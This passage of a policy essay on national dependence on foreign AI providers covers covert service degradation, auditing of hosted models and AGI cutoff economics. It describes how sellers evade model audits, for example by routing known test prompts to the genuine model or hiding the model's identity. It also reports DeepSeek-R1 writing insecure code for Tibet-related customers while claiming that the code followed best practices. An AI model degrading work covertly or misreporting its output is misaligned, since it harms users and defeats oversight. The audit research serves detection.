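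The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* lists three causes. Some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses more often than it should have. At the peak, the faults affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026). InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) says the decline at first looked like normal variation. Anthropic closed the incident on 17 September, six weeks after the first bug appeared, according to its incident record, *Model output quality* (2025).

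Anthropic took weeks to find the problem even though it could inspect its own servers, and its customers could see only the model's answers. Some accused the company of lowering quality on purpose, which it denied. The denial is plausible, since Anthropic had little to gain from releasing broken code, but customers had no way to check it. If a provider were caught degrading its service for a particular country, it could blame a bug, and the events of 2025 would make that excuse believable.

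### How many questions it takes

Suppose a ministry keeps a set of test questions, and a model answers 80 per cent of them correctly. The provider then secretly changes the model, and its true success rate falls to 75 per cent. The score also varies by chance from one test to the next, so the ministry needs enough questions to tell whether the model has really got worse.

A common standard is that a test should raise a false alarm only 5 per cent of the time when nothing has changed, and should catch a real fall 80 per cent of the time. The number of questions the ministry must ask before the change, and again after it, is then roughly

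n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates before and after. The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of catching a fall. For a fall from 80 to 75 per cent,

n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.05² ≈ 1,100.

A ministry can manage that if a computer marks the answers. But a provider that wanted to hide the change would not apply it to everything. If only one request in a hundred suffers the same fall, the overall success rate drops from 80 to 79.95 per cent. The difference is a hundred times smaller, and because the formula squares it, the ministry needs nearly ten thousand times as many questions:

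| Share of requests affected | Overall success rate after the change | Questions needed before and again after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 75% | 1,100 |
| 16% (the peak share in the Claude faults) | 79.2% | 40,000 |
| 10% | 79.5% | 100,000 |
| 1% | 79.95% | 10 million |

A ministry that runs the test every week will also get two or three false alarms a year from an honest provider. It can set a stricter limit to reduce them, but then it needs more questions.

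An auditor who correctly guesses which kind of request the provider has chosen to degrade can test only that kind. About 1,100 such questions, asked before and after the suspected change, would again be enough to detect it. A government that fears sabotage should therefore test the model on the work an adversary would most want to spoil, such as code for the power grid.

### Did DeepSeek write worse code for Tibet?

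The American security company CrowdStrike tested a guess of this kind on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model. Its *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) examines whether R1 writes less secure code when its instructions mention subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive.

The researchers combined each of 50 programming tasks with 121 variations in the description of the customer. One variation was an industrial control system based in Tibet, and others mentioned Uyghurs or Taiwan. None of these details was relevant to the programming. They sent each of the 6,050 combinations five times, for a total of 30,250 requests, and had another AI model score the code for security. A human also scored 85 of the answers to check the AI judge, which was 91 per cent accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

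R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19 per cent of cases when it was given no description of the customer. The rate rose to 27.2 per cent for the control system in Tibet, a relative increase of 43 per cent. R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, in 45 per cent of cases.

Customers can see a refusal, but they may not notice degraded work. In one example, R1 wrote payment software for a financial institution in Tibet that stored secret values in the code and was not valid code. R1 nevertheless told the user that the software followed PayPal's best practices. When the prompt did not mention Tibet, R1 did the same task securely.

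The number of requests makes the figures look more solid than they are. Each description of the customer got only 250 answers (50 tasks, five times each). By the formula above, a reliable test for a rise from 19 to 27.2 per cent needs about 410 answers on each side. With 121 variations, a few would also look bad by chance. CrowdStrike says that several differences were statistically significant but doesn't say whether it allowed for the number of comparisons. But it found significant effects for Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a pattern one would expect from political training and not from chance.

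Even if the effect is real, it could be an accident rather than sabotage. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training for that purpose may have taught R1 to associate certain groups with bad things. That association could then have affected the code it writes. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training a model on one narrow task makes it behave badly on others.

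The test is therefore weak evidence about Chinese intentions, but it is better evidence that a model can do worse work for some customers than for others without those customers being told. It also shows that open weights are a limited fallback, because a user who downloads R1 is safe from later changes by DeepSeek but not from anything already in the weights. Open weights did make the problem easier to find, since CrowdStrike could test the raw model without going through DeepSeek's own service.

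### How an audit of a hosted model works

CrowdStrike knew which model it was testing, but customers of a hosted model have to rely on what the seller tells them. Since 2024, researchers have developed several ways to check the seller's claim.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare a seller's answers with those of a trusted copy of the same model. An auditor can run their test as follows:

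1. Send about 25 prompts, ten times each, to both the seller and the trusted copy.
2. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which both have the same token.
3. Add the average match among the seller's answers to the average match among the trusted ones, then subtract twice the average match between the two groups.
4. Shuffle the answers between the groups many times and recalculate. If the real result is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the two models probably differ.

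Suppose two answers from the same group match at 12 positions on average, but answers from different groups match at only 9. The result is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If both groups came from the same model, the result would be close to zero.

In simulations, the test had a median 77.4 per cent chance of detecting hidden watermarks or quantization, which stores a model's parameters less precisely to save memory. Gao and colleagues then used it on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's open-weight Llama models in the summer of 2024, and found that 11 differed from the originals. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The test cannot show why a service differs, and different answers are not always worse.

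In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied how a dishonest seller could avoid detection. When the seller used a quantized model for only a fifth of requests, the equality test did no better than chance. Software they trained to recognise quantized models from their writing was right about half the time, also no better than chance. A seller can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Asking the model for its name doesn't help much, because the seller can use a hidden instruction to make it give a different one.

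More recent audits can detect rarer substitutions. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) measures how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. Honest sellers' settings differ, and some make all the answers more or less surprising, so the method adjusts for that shift before counting the answers that still look out of place. With 200 requests, it had at least a 69 per cent chance of detecting substitution in 10 per cent of answers in 13 of 16 test settings. It wrongly flagged ordinary honest services at most 7 per cent of the time.

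The audit worked less well when 5 per cent of the answers came from a substitute model, and when the substitute closely resembled the advertised one. In one setting, the seller substituted the previous version from the same developer, and the audit had at most a 7 per cent chance of detecting it, even when a quarter of the answers came from the older model. An older version of the same model would be an obvious choice for a provider that wanted to hold a country back by a few months.

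### When the provider is the suspect

The equality test and API-TAIL both need a trusted source for the genuine model. An auditor can download an open-weight model, but a government with the machines to run it would need the seller less. Outside auditors do not have the weights of closed models such as Claude.

For closed models, auditors usually treat the developer's own service as genuine and check resellers against it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", which sell unofficial access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in places that the developers do not serve. Of 24 such services, 11 failed a test of the model's identity. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82 per cent of a set of medical questions correctly through Google, but only about 37 per cent through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that such results do not prove which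 model was running or what the operator intended. Still, the results suggest that an open cutoff can also lead to hidden degradation, because it drives some users to resellers who may give them a worse model under the same name.

Another audit, *KBF* (2026), compares the facts that models can recall. It detected all 155 substitutions in its tests and raised no false alarms when it compared 16 genuine services with themselves. But its reference is also the official service. If Anthropic gave French customers a weaker model, a French reseller that supplied that model unchanged would pass the audit.

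A customer can instead compare a provider's current outputs with its earlier ones. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent models the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities they gave to possible next tokens. They checked 189 services hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They also asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply, and the other two said they could not share details.

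Many providers don't reveal these probabilities, so the 2026 study by Chauvin and colleagues uses only the answers. It looks for very short prompts to which a model gives two different first tokens about equally often. Even a tiny change to the model can make one of them disappear. The study checked 53 services daily for 23 days and found changes in eight. One change matched a public notice from Together AI, which hosts open models, that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a newer, larger one.

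These methods are cheap and very sensitive, but they don't show whether a change made the model worse. They would also miss a service that was already degraded when monitoring began, or one that gives worse answers only on certain subjects. A provider could recognise the monitoring prompts and answer them with the old model. Chauvin and colleagues argue in the 2025 study that getting caught doing this would harm the provider more than the undisclosed change itself.

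Differential GPS could correct the satellites' error because its stations already knew their true positions. Allied governments could create a rough equivalent for AI by sending the same questions from accounts in several countries and comparing the answers. If a ministry in Paris consistently got worse answers than a company in Chicago, it would have good reason to ask why. The method would work only if the provider didn't recognise the accounts and the questions covered the subjects in which it had degraded the model. It would also fail if everyone outside the United States got the weaker model and no American account took part.

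Secure hardware could give firmer proof. Some Nvidia chips can certify which software and weights they are running, and Cai and colleagues found that this reduced a busy server's total output by less than 3 per cent. But the provider has to offer the certificate, and the customer has to trust the chip maker. A government worried about the US government would find this a weak safeguard, because Nvidia is an American company too. A certificate also wouldn't reveal a flaw that was in the weights from the start.

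### What a provider state could gain

Covert degradation makes most sense against a rival that the provider state wants to slow down. It could waste months of a laboratory's time or leave flaws in software while the target kept paying for the service.

Larger harm is easier to detect, however. Suppose a provider lowers an agent's success rate on each step from 99 to 98 per cent. Over a 20-step task, the chance of success falls from 82 to 67 per cent. By the formula above, a customer could detect that fall by comparing about 130 attempts at the whole task from before the change with as many from after it. To do much damage without detection, the provider would have to degrade only a few very valuable requests. It would need to know which ones mattered, and a careful review of the work might still find the flaw.

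People at the provider would also have to build and maintain the system that treats one country differently, and any of them could reveal it. The legal basis is also unclear. Chavez describes Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, an American law that can compel a provider to secretly help spy on foreigners abroad. (It lapsed in June 2026, but existing surveillance can continue into 2027.) The sanctions and export controls that Chavez treats as the basis for cutoffs forbid a company to supply a customer, which is different from ordering it to keep supplying the customer with a worse service.

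To get a concession, the provider state would have to reveal what it had done and offer to stop. The target would then need to believe that full quality had returned, which it could hardly check. The earlier formula values the threat at (*p* − *r*) × the loss, where *r* is the chance that the harm continues after the target complies. If the target puts *p* at 0.9 and *r* at 0.7, the threat is worth a fifth of the loss. An open cutoff is better for bargaining because a customer can see at once whether its account works again.

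If discovered, covert degradation would probably harm the provider more than an open cutoff of the same size. The target would have to recheck its past work, and customers in other countries would wonder whether they had been targets too. Chavez wants Washington to say which legal power it is using whenever it restricts an ally's access, so that nobody can pass off a government order as the company's own decision. Such a rule would make it easier to believe that a fault was innocent.

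Suspicion can have effects even if no degradation happens. The Pentagon's reasons for removing Claude included the fear that Anthropic could change the model, although no one had shown that the company had done so to cause harm. In Europe, fear of an open cutoff has already influenced policy. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, said in June 2026 that new legislation aimed partly to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over critical systems. The proposal would sort cloud and AI services into four levels of assurance and require government agencies to use the higher levels for sensitive work.

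A provider state may welcome such fears in a rival, because a rival that avoids a good service loses its benefits. But the same fears reduce the provider's leverage over customers it wants to keep. Suppose a service is worth 100 a month to a customer and a substitute is worth 80, so a cutoff costs the customer 20 a month once it has switched. If the customer comes to distrust the provider and spends 10 a month checking its answers, the service is worth only 90. A cutoff would then cost the customer 10 a month, provided it trusts the substitute enough not to check those answers too.

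## Would dependence on an AGI provider be deeper?

Each service in the cases so far did a fairly narrow job. SWIFT carries payment messages, GPS gives position and time, and the Pentagon used Claude mainly to summarise information and write software. AGI would do most of the cognitive work that people do, so a country that relied on it would seem to have much more to lose. No such system exists yet, and the argument for deeper dependence is an inference from five premises:

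1. AGI would do work in every sector, so its withdrawal would hit all of them at once.
2. People and organisations would lose the ability to do that work themselves.
3. The workforce needed to build a substitute would consist largely of the AGI that had gone.
4. Progress would be fast, so any fallback would soon lose much of its value.
5. A single project would build AGI, leaving no rival supplier.

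Breadth makes the loss large, and the other premises take away the usual ways of reducing it. Each of them could be wrong.

### Work in every sector

When a cutoff hits one industry, the others can help by taking on its workers, paying for repairs and supplying substitutes. If banks, hospitals, ministries and power companies all lost part of their workforce on the same day, they would compete for the same spare staff and computing power.

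But AGI could be in use everywhere and still do a limited share of the work, because someone would still have to build houses and test medicines. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) puts this objection into a growth model. Moravec's paradox is that physical skills are often harder for machines than abstract reasoning. In the model, some physical tasks are bottlenecks. If machines can never do an essential one, people stay in production no matter how much computing power there is. This result depends on the assumption that such tasks exist, but robots may eventually learn to do them.

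Adoption may also be slow. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) reviews the main growth models of advanced AI and calls their results "radically assumption-sensitive". These results depend on how many tasks AI can do, how easily it replaces other inputs, and how quickly firms adopt it and reorganise. A country that adopts AGI slowly keeps its old staff and procedures for longer, so it loses less in a cutoff.

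A country that limits its dependence on an AGI provider also gains less before any cutoff. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers, influential countries that lack a leading AI developer, such as Britain or Japan, can compete and even lead in adapting AI to their economies. If that is right, the best economic strategy for these countries also leaves them most exposed to a cutoff.

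### How much output would a country lose?

A simple formula shows how the loss depends on the amount of work AI does. Suppose a country's output was 1 before the cutoff. Let *A* be the share of AI service that it still has afterwards, including any fallback. Let *a* be the weight of AI in production, roughly its share of production costs before the cutoff. Output is then

Y = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/A).

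If AI has a weight of 0.4 and half the service remains, output is 1 / (0.6 + 0.8), or 0.71, a fall of 29 per cent. The formula gives these losses:

| AI service left | Loss of output at a = 0.1 | Loss of output at a = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9% | 29% |
| 90% | 1% | 4% |

A good fallback removes more than four-fifths of the loss from a cutoff, whether AI does a little of the work or a lot. A country with a poor fallback has much more reason to worry about how far it has adopted AI.

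The formula assumes that other inputs, such as people and machines, cannot easily replace AI. In other words, the elasticity of substitution, σ, is low, at one half. If AI becomes 10 per cent more expensive compared with other inputs, firms cut their use of it, relative to those inputs, by only about 5 per cent. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) uses the same value to represent a strong need for technology and human skill to work together, and contrasts it with an elasticity of 5. For any value of σ other than 0 or 1, the formula is

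Y = [(1 − a) + a × A^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1)).

At 0 output falls in step with AI, and at 1 the formula becomes Y = A^a. If half the service remains, the losses are:

| How easily other inputs replace AI | Loss at a = 0.1 | Loss at a = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (σ = 0) | 50% | 50% |
| With difficulty (σ = 0.5) | 9% | 29% |
| Moderately (σ = 1) | 7% | 24% |
| Easily (σ = 5) | 5% | 21% |

If nothing can replace AI, losing half of it idles half the country's workers and machines, whatever the weight of AI. With an elasticity of one half or more, the weight matters much more than the exact elasticity. If AI is easy to replace, the loss is still 21 per cent at the larger weight, because the country has lost half of a very important input and has no more of the others than before.

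A country that lost access to AGI might not have enough workers to replace it, even though AGI by definition imitates human work, which people can presumably do themselves. If AGI did the work of 90 million people in a country with 30 million workers, those workers could take over at most a third of it, and only by leaving their own jobs.

### Germany without Russian gas

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 tested this kind of reasoning. Germany had been buying about 55 per cent of its natural gas from Russia, and its economists and business leaders argued over what would happen if the supply stopped. *What if?* (Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, 2022) forecast a fall in GDP of between 0.5 and 3 per cent. Studies paid for by trade unions and business associations predicted losses of 6 to 12 per cent.

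The pessimists feared that a gas shortage would spread through supply chains, with less gas leading to less glass, then fewer bottles, then less medicine. If nothing could replace gas at any stage, losing a fifth of it would reduce total output by a fifth, however little was spent on gas. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) shows that even slight flexibility makes the loss much smaller. With gas at about 1 per cent of German spending and an elasticity of substitution of only 0.05, losing a fifth of the gas reduces output by 2.7 per cent.

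Russia began cutting gas deliveries sharply in June 2022 and shut off its main pipeline to Germany at the end of August. From July to the following March, Germany lost Russian gas equal to 41 per cent of its usual consumption. Extra gas from other countries made up 33 per cent of usual consumption, and German users cut their consumption by 20 per cent, so the country could add to its stores. Production fell by almost 20 per cent in energy-intensive industries but only slightly in the rest of industry. Firms probably avoided a chain reaction through the rest of industry partly by importing gas-intensive products instead of making them. GDP fell by 0.4 per cent in the last quarter of 2022 and then stagnated.

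Krebs (2023), in *The Energy Crisis in Germany*, objects that the crisis should be measured against what would have happened without it. Forecasters had expected strong growth. A year after the crisis began, output was 4.3 per cent below their forecasts and real wages were 3.4 per cent below. Krebs adds that Germany avoided an actual gas shortage through government decisions and luck.

The 4.3 per cent includes all the economic effects of the war, so it probably overstates the effect of losing gas. Both sides were also judging their own work, since Moll and Schularick had helped write the optimistic forecast and Krebs had written one of the pessimistic ones. Even so, Krebs's figure is much closer to 3 per cent than to 12. The most pessimistic forecasts assumed a shortage that never happened, so the winter did not fully test them.

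Fear of the cutoff may have given Russia more leverage than the cutoff itself. Moll and colleagues argue that German leaders probably overestimated Germany's dependence and were more cautious towards Russia than they needed to be. A government that has never tried to work without AI could also overestimate its dependence, which would benefit a provider state.

The German case is a good reason to distrust claims that an economy will collapse because one input is irreplaceable. But gas had a very small weight. The same formula, with the same elasticity of 0.05 and the same loss of a fifth of the supply, gives much worse results for a more important input:

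| Weight of the input | Loss of output |
|---|---|
| 1% (gas in Germany) | 2.7% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 40% | 16% |

With no flexibility, the loss would be 20 per cent in every row. A little flexibility avoids most of that loss when the input's weight is small, but only about a fifth of it when the weight is 40 per cent. Germany also found other sellers for most of the missing gas, and its managers and engineers worked out how to use less. A country cut off from AGI might have no other seller, and it might already have handed much of its management and engineering to the AGI.

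### Could people take the work back?

The studies of people who lost an AI tool cover weeks or months, so they can't show how much skill people in a profession would lose over twenty years. But a country could lose capacity even if nobody forgot anything. Suppose an office of 100 people gives most of its work to AGI and keeps only 20 of them. After a cutoff, those 20 could do only a fifth of the old work, even if they had kept all their skills.

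Sensible economic policy might hasten the loss of human skills. In an interview with Tom Reed, Leicht recommended flexible labour laws so that workers can move quickly into jobs that AI does badly, because firms that keep people in their old jobs will lose to foreign competitors. That may be good for growth, but people who change jobs stop practising their old skills, and new workers never learn them.

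However, a government doesn't have to preserve every skill. It could pay some staff to practise running payments, power grids and emergency care without AGI, much as it pays for military reserves. An older model running on the country's own machines could also do part of the work and teach people the rest. Losing human skills is therefore most dangerous where the fallback model is also poor, or where AGI has expanded a service far beyond what people ever provided.

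### Who would build the substitute?

Huawei could replace Android partly because it kept its engineers when the United States cut off its supplies. A country that lost AGI might lose both the technology and the engineering labor needed to replace it. Leicht told Reed that coding agents already make up much of the talent base of the leading AI companies, and that the best agents are American. A European project with excellent researchers but no access to Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex would work much more slowly. Its American competitors would be using their best internal models, so the gap would keep widening.

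Building a frontier model would be hard even with the agents. Leicht estimates that allied middle powers would need about $500 billion over four years and some 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, and that every six months of delay adds about $100 billion. A group of rich countries could afford this, but he doubts that any finance ministry would pay its share for a project that has no clear customers and that Washington could obstruct.

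However, a builder can start without the newest agent. Leicht suggests securing American agents for the first stage, then switching to the project's own model as soon as possible. Builders could also use an open-weight model. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so after two years the same performance takes an eighth as much. They conclude that a determined state can always build last year's model.

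Losing AGI would therefore slow the builders but not stop them, and the country would have to plan around an older system for years. It would also have to check who its partners were. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index of national AI projects in which about 70 per cent had a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American.

### A fallback that falls behind

In late 2026, the best open-weight models were only three or four months behind the frontier on general tests. Carnegie's Chokepoint World scenario combines a much larger gap with fast progress, so open-weight models would quickly lose value as a fallback.

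Suppose a country falls back on a model that gives it 90 per cent of its old AI service and never improves, while AI elsewhere keeps getting better. The table shows how far its output would fall short of what it would have been with continued access:

| AI service elsewhere, compared with the day of the cutoff | Shortfall at a = 0.1 | Shortfall at a = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 1% | 4% |
| Twice as much | 6% | 23% |
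| Four times as much | 9% | 33% |
| Unlimited | 11% | 43% |

A loss that looked minor on the first day can thus become very large. But most of the damage comes early, and the loss has a ceiling because, in this formula, countries with access also need people, machines and materials. However much AI they have, their output can't rise above 1 / (1 − a), which is 1.67 at the larger weight. The ceiling rises if AI takes over more kinds of work, and it disappears if AI can easily replace the other inputs.

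Similar limits may apply to progress in AI itself. People fear an ever-growing gap largely because they expect better AI to do better AI research, which would produce still better AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models this loop and shows how it could weaken if human labour, computing power or data became scarce. A thousand more AI researchers would add little if they were all waiting for chips to run their experiments. Progress could still be fast, but the leader would find it harder to widen the gap.

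The value of a lead also depends on how quickly companies can put the AI's output to use. Leicht gives the example of an American company that discovers a new material a few months before a European one. If each then needs 24 months to make a product from it, the head start hardly matters. If automated factories can build, test and improve a product quickly, the American company starts each round earlier and its product is always better. It might also patent the discovery first. Software development is already fast enough for a short lead to matter in some fields, such as cybersecurity, but most manufacturing is not.

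### One project or several?

Several American companies sell frontier models today, but some proposals would merge western AGI development into one project, usually under the US government. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, examines what this would change. Competing companies have a strong incentive to sell better products sooner, to more people and at lower prices. A single project would lack that incentive, and no rival could force it to release its best system. It would also work more closely with the US government, because officials would deal with only one organisation.

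Replacing several American AGI companies with a single government project might change little for a dependent state, because Washington already has legal power over all the companies. A cutoff order is harder to carry out with several companies, though, since each has its own customers, lawyers and lobbyists. In a single government project, the people who decide on a cutoff and those who carry it out might work for the same employer.

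As a remedy, Forethought suggests that the project could let many private companies adapt its models and compete to sell access. But a later government could end this competition, since it would exist only because the government allowed it, whereas companies that compete to survive don't need permission to look for foreign customers.

A single project is also far from certain, and China would probably remain a rival supplier even if one emerged. A merger might strengthen that rival, since Forethought thinks it could prompt China to centralise and speed up its own work. As the finance figures showed, even a supplier with a tenth of the market can greatly weaken a chokepoint if it has spare capacity and is willing to serve the target.

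*Technological Chokepoints* (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026), a report for the Tony Blair Institute, rates Singapore's exposure as extremely high for chips and model training but only moderate for the use of models. The rating for use is lower partly because of open models and partly because services such as OpenRouter and Amazon's Bedrock make switching easy.

Cloud computing is much harder to leave. Sim and colleagues report that Amazon and Microsoft take 70 to 80 per cent of the revenue in the British market and that fewer than 1 per cent of customers switch provider each year. If customers bought AGI as part of a cloud service that also held their records and ran their other software, they could find it just as hard to leave, even with several models to choose from.

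Joint control is another possible answer. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively favours a project run by a coalition of democracies that includes the United States. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* proposes giving members fixed voting power and offering countries outside the project major benefits and credible assurances that nobody will later violate their sovereignty. A vote would give a member some say over a cutoff, but its value in a crisis would depend on where the data centres were and whose laws their operators had to obey.

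### What the provider state would lose

The production example counts only the target's losses. The economist John Leahy made a similar criticism when Clayton and colleagues presented their work on economic coercion at a conference. He asked why their model focused on the target when the coercing state's capacity and willingness might matter too.

A cutoff would also cost the provider money. About a third of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). Such a company would lose little revenue by cutting off one medium-sized country, but a great deal by cutting off all its foreign customers. A government project that didn't depend on sales would have less to lose.

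The United States also needs supplies from some of the countries it could cut off. ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan is central to manufacturing them, and a few Korean and American companies make the fast memory that goes with them. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) concludes that nobody in this supply chain is fully autonomous. American chip designers and cloud companies rely on Asian factories, which rely on foreign equipment and materials.

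But the two sides' threats work at different speeds. Washington could withdraw an AI service at very short notice, as it did in June 2026. If the Netherlands stopped exporting chipmaking machines, existing chip factories could keep running for a while, and American data centres could keep using the chips they had. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) ties the power of a chokepoint to inventories and the time needed to build new capacity, as well as to market share. An embargo on chips or machines would mainly slow future growth, so threatening one would deter a long AI cutoff better than a short one. However, even a short delay could hurt if AI progress depended on ever more chips.

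No other company can make ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines, yet according to *The Future's Not Set*, an essay replying to Leicht's $500 billion proposal, this gave Europe almost no leverage in negotiations over export controls, because the United States could respond to any Dutch refusal with pressure over defence, finance or trade. The essay recommends that middle powers pool what they control, including Dutch chipmaking machines, Korean memory, Japanese equipment, and Canadian and Norwegian energy. It acknowledges that Washington might break up the coalition one member at a time, but a failed coalition would cost far less than a failed $500 billion model.

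Countries can also offer sites for data centres. In the full interview, which the careers organisation 80,000 Hours published, Leicht describes a deal in which a country helps an AI company build a large data centre within one to two years, and the company promises to release its models there on the same terms as in the United States. If Washington later wanted to restrict that country's access, the company would lobby against the restriction to protect its own contracts and investment.

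Leicht expects this to work for ordinary commercial models but less well for the most sensitive ones, for which the host country would also have to meet American security standards, including on its ties with China. A data centre on the host's own soil is not a fallback either, because the host probably couldn't run the company's model without the company's help, though it could cut off the data centre's electricity.

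Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China as part of an arrangement that includes a huge AI campus. This is some of the best evidence that access to AI can win concessions from a government. But the United States was offering new computing power, and the UAE could have refused without losing anything it already relied on.

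### Would access be enough?

In a later essay on how middle powers could avoid being left behind, Forethought begins with an extreme scenario in which American companies build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and the United States comes to produce, say, 99 per cent of the world's output. It still argues that continued access to frontier AI might be enough to keep middle powers economically relevant indefinitely.

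AI creates economic value only when combined with other inputs, such as factories, physical labour, expert knowledge, trusted brands and relationships with suppliers. Companies that sell a general-purpose technology often capture only a small share of its benefits, and competing AI companies would push one another's prices down. Most of the benefit would then go to the owners of those other inputs, most of which are outside the United States.

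This argument depends on competition between AI companies, so a single project that could charge high prices would weaken it. Cheap robots and automated factories, which the United States could build at home, would also weaken it. Leicht sees the same danger for countries that rely on controlling a bottleneck, because the United States has an incentive to rebuild its own industry and do without them.

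Even if the argument is right, it describes a country that prospers as long as it has access. Suppose AGI adds 100 a year to a country's output and the provider charges 20 for it. The country gains 80 a year, and it would lose that 80 in a cutoff if it had no fallback. The provider would lose at most 20. If competition cut the price to 10, the country would lose 90 and the provider at most 10. A lower price therefore increases the customer's loss from a cutoff and reduces the provider's. The provider state would lose more than the provider, however, if its own economy relied on what the country made with AGI.

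Forethought therefore wants middle powers to secure their access early, while the United States needs their help against China. It recommends building data centres for American companies, using AI widely, buying shares in the developers and supporting American foreign policy. It also wants middle powers to have a credible alternative, which it thinks can only be China. If Washington refused access, they would threaten to sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Forethought admits that this is far outside what politicians would now consider. Turning to China would also replace dependence on one government with dependence on another, and the plan depends on China staying close enough to the frontier to be worth buying from.

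Forethought expects the middle powers' bargaining power to shrink as the United States pulls ahead economically and militarily. While the American government still relies on Taiwanese chips and allied support, it has to take its suppliers' interests into account. If AGI later helps it build its own chip factories and weapons, it can break its promises with less serious consequences. A middle power might then stand to lose more from a cutoff each year while having less to threaten in return. This depends on the United States gaining such a lead, and the bottlenecks that might slow AI progress would also slow the loss of bargaining power.

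A promise that holds only while both sides need each other offers little protection against this danger, so Forethought looks for ways to make promises last longer. Allies could demand the means to disable American data centres if Washington withdrew access. They could also insist that the developers train superintelligence to refuse to help any country crush another, and perhaps to guarantee equal access.

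As the essay acknowledges, the second idea would bind the United States only if the country could no longer retrain the system, switch it off or build a stronger one without the restriction. An American government would have to hand over that control permanently, and other countries would have to verify that it had done so.
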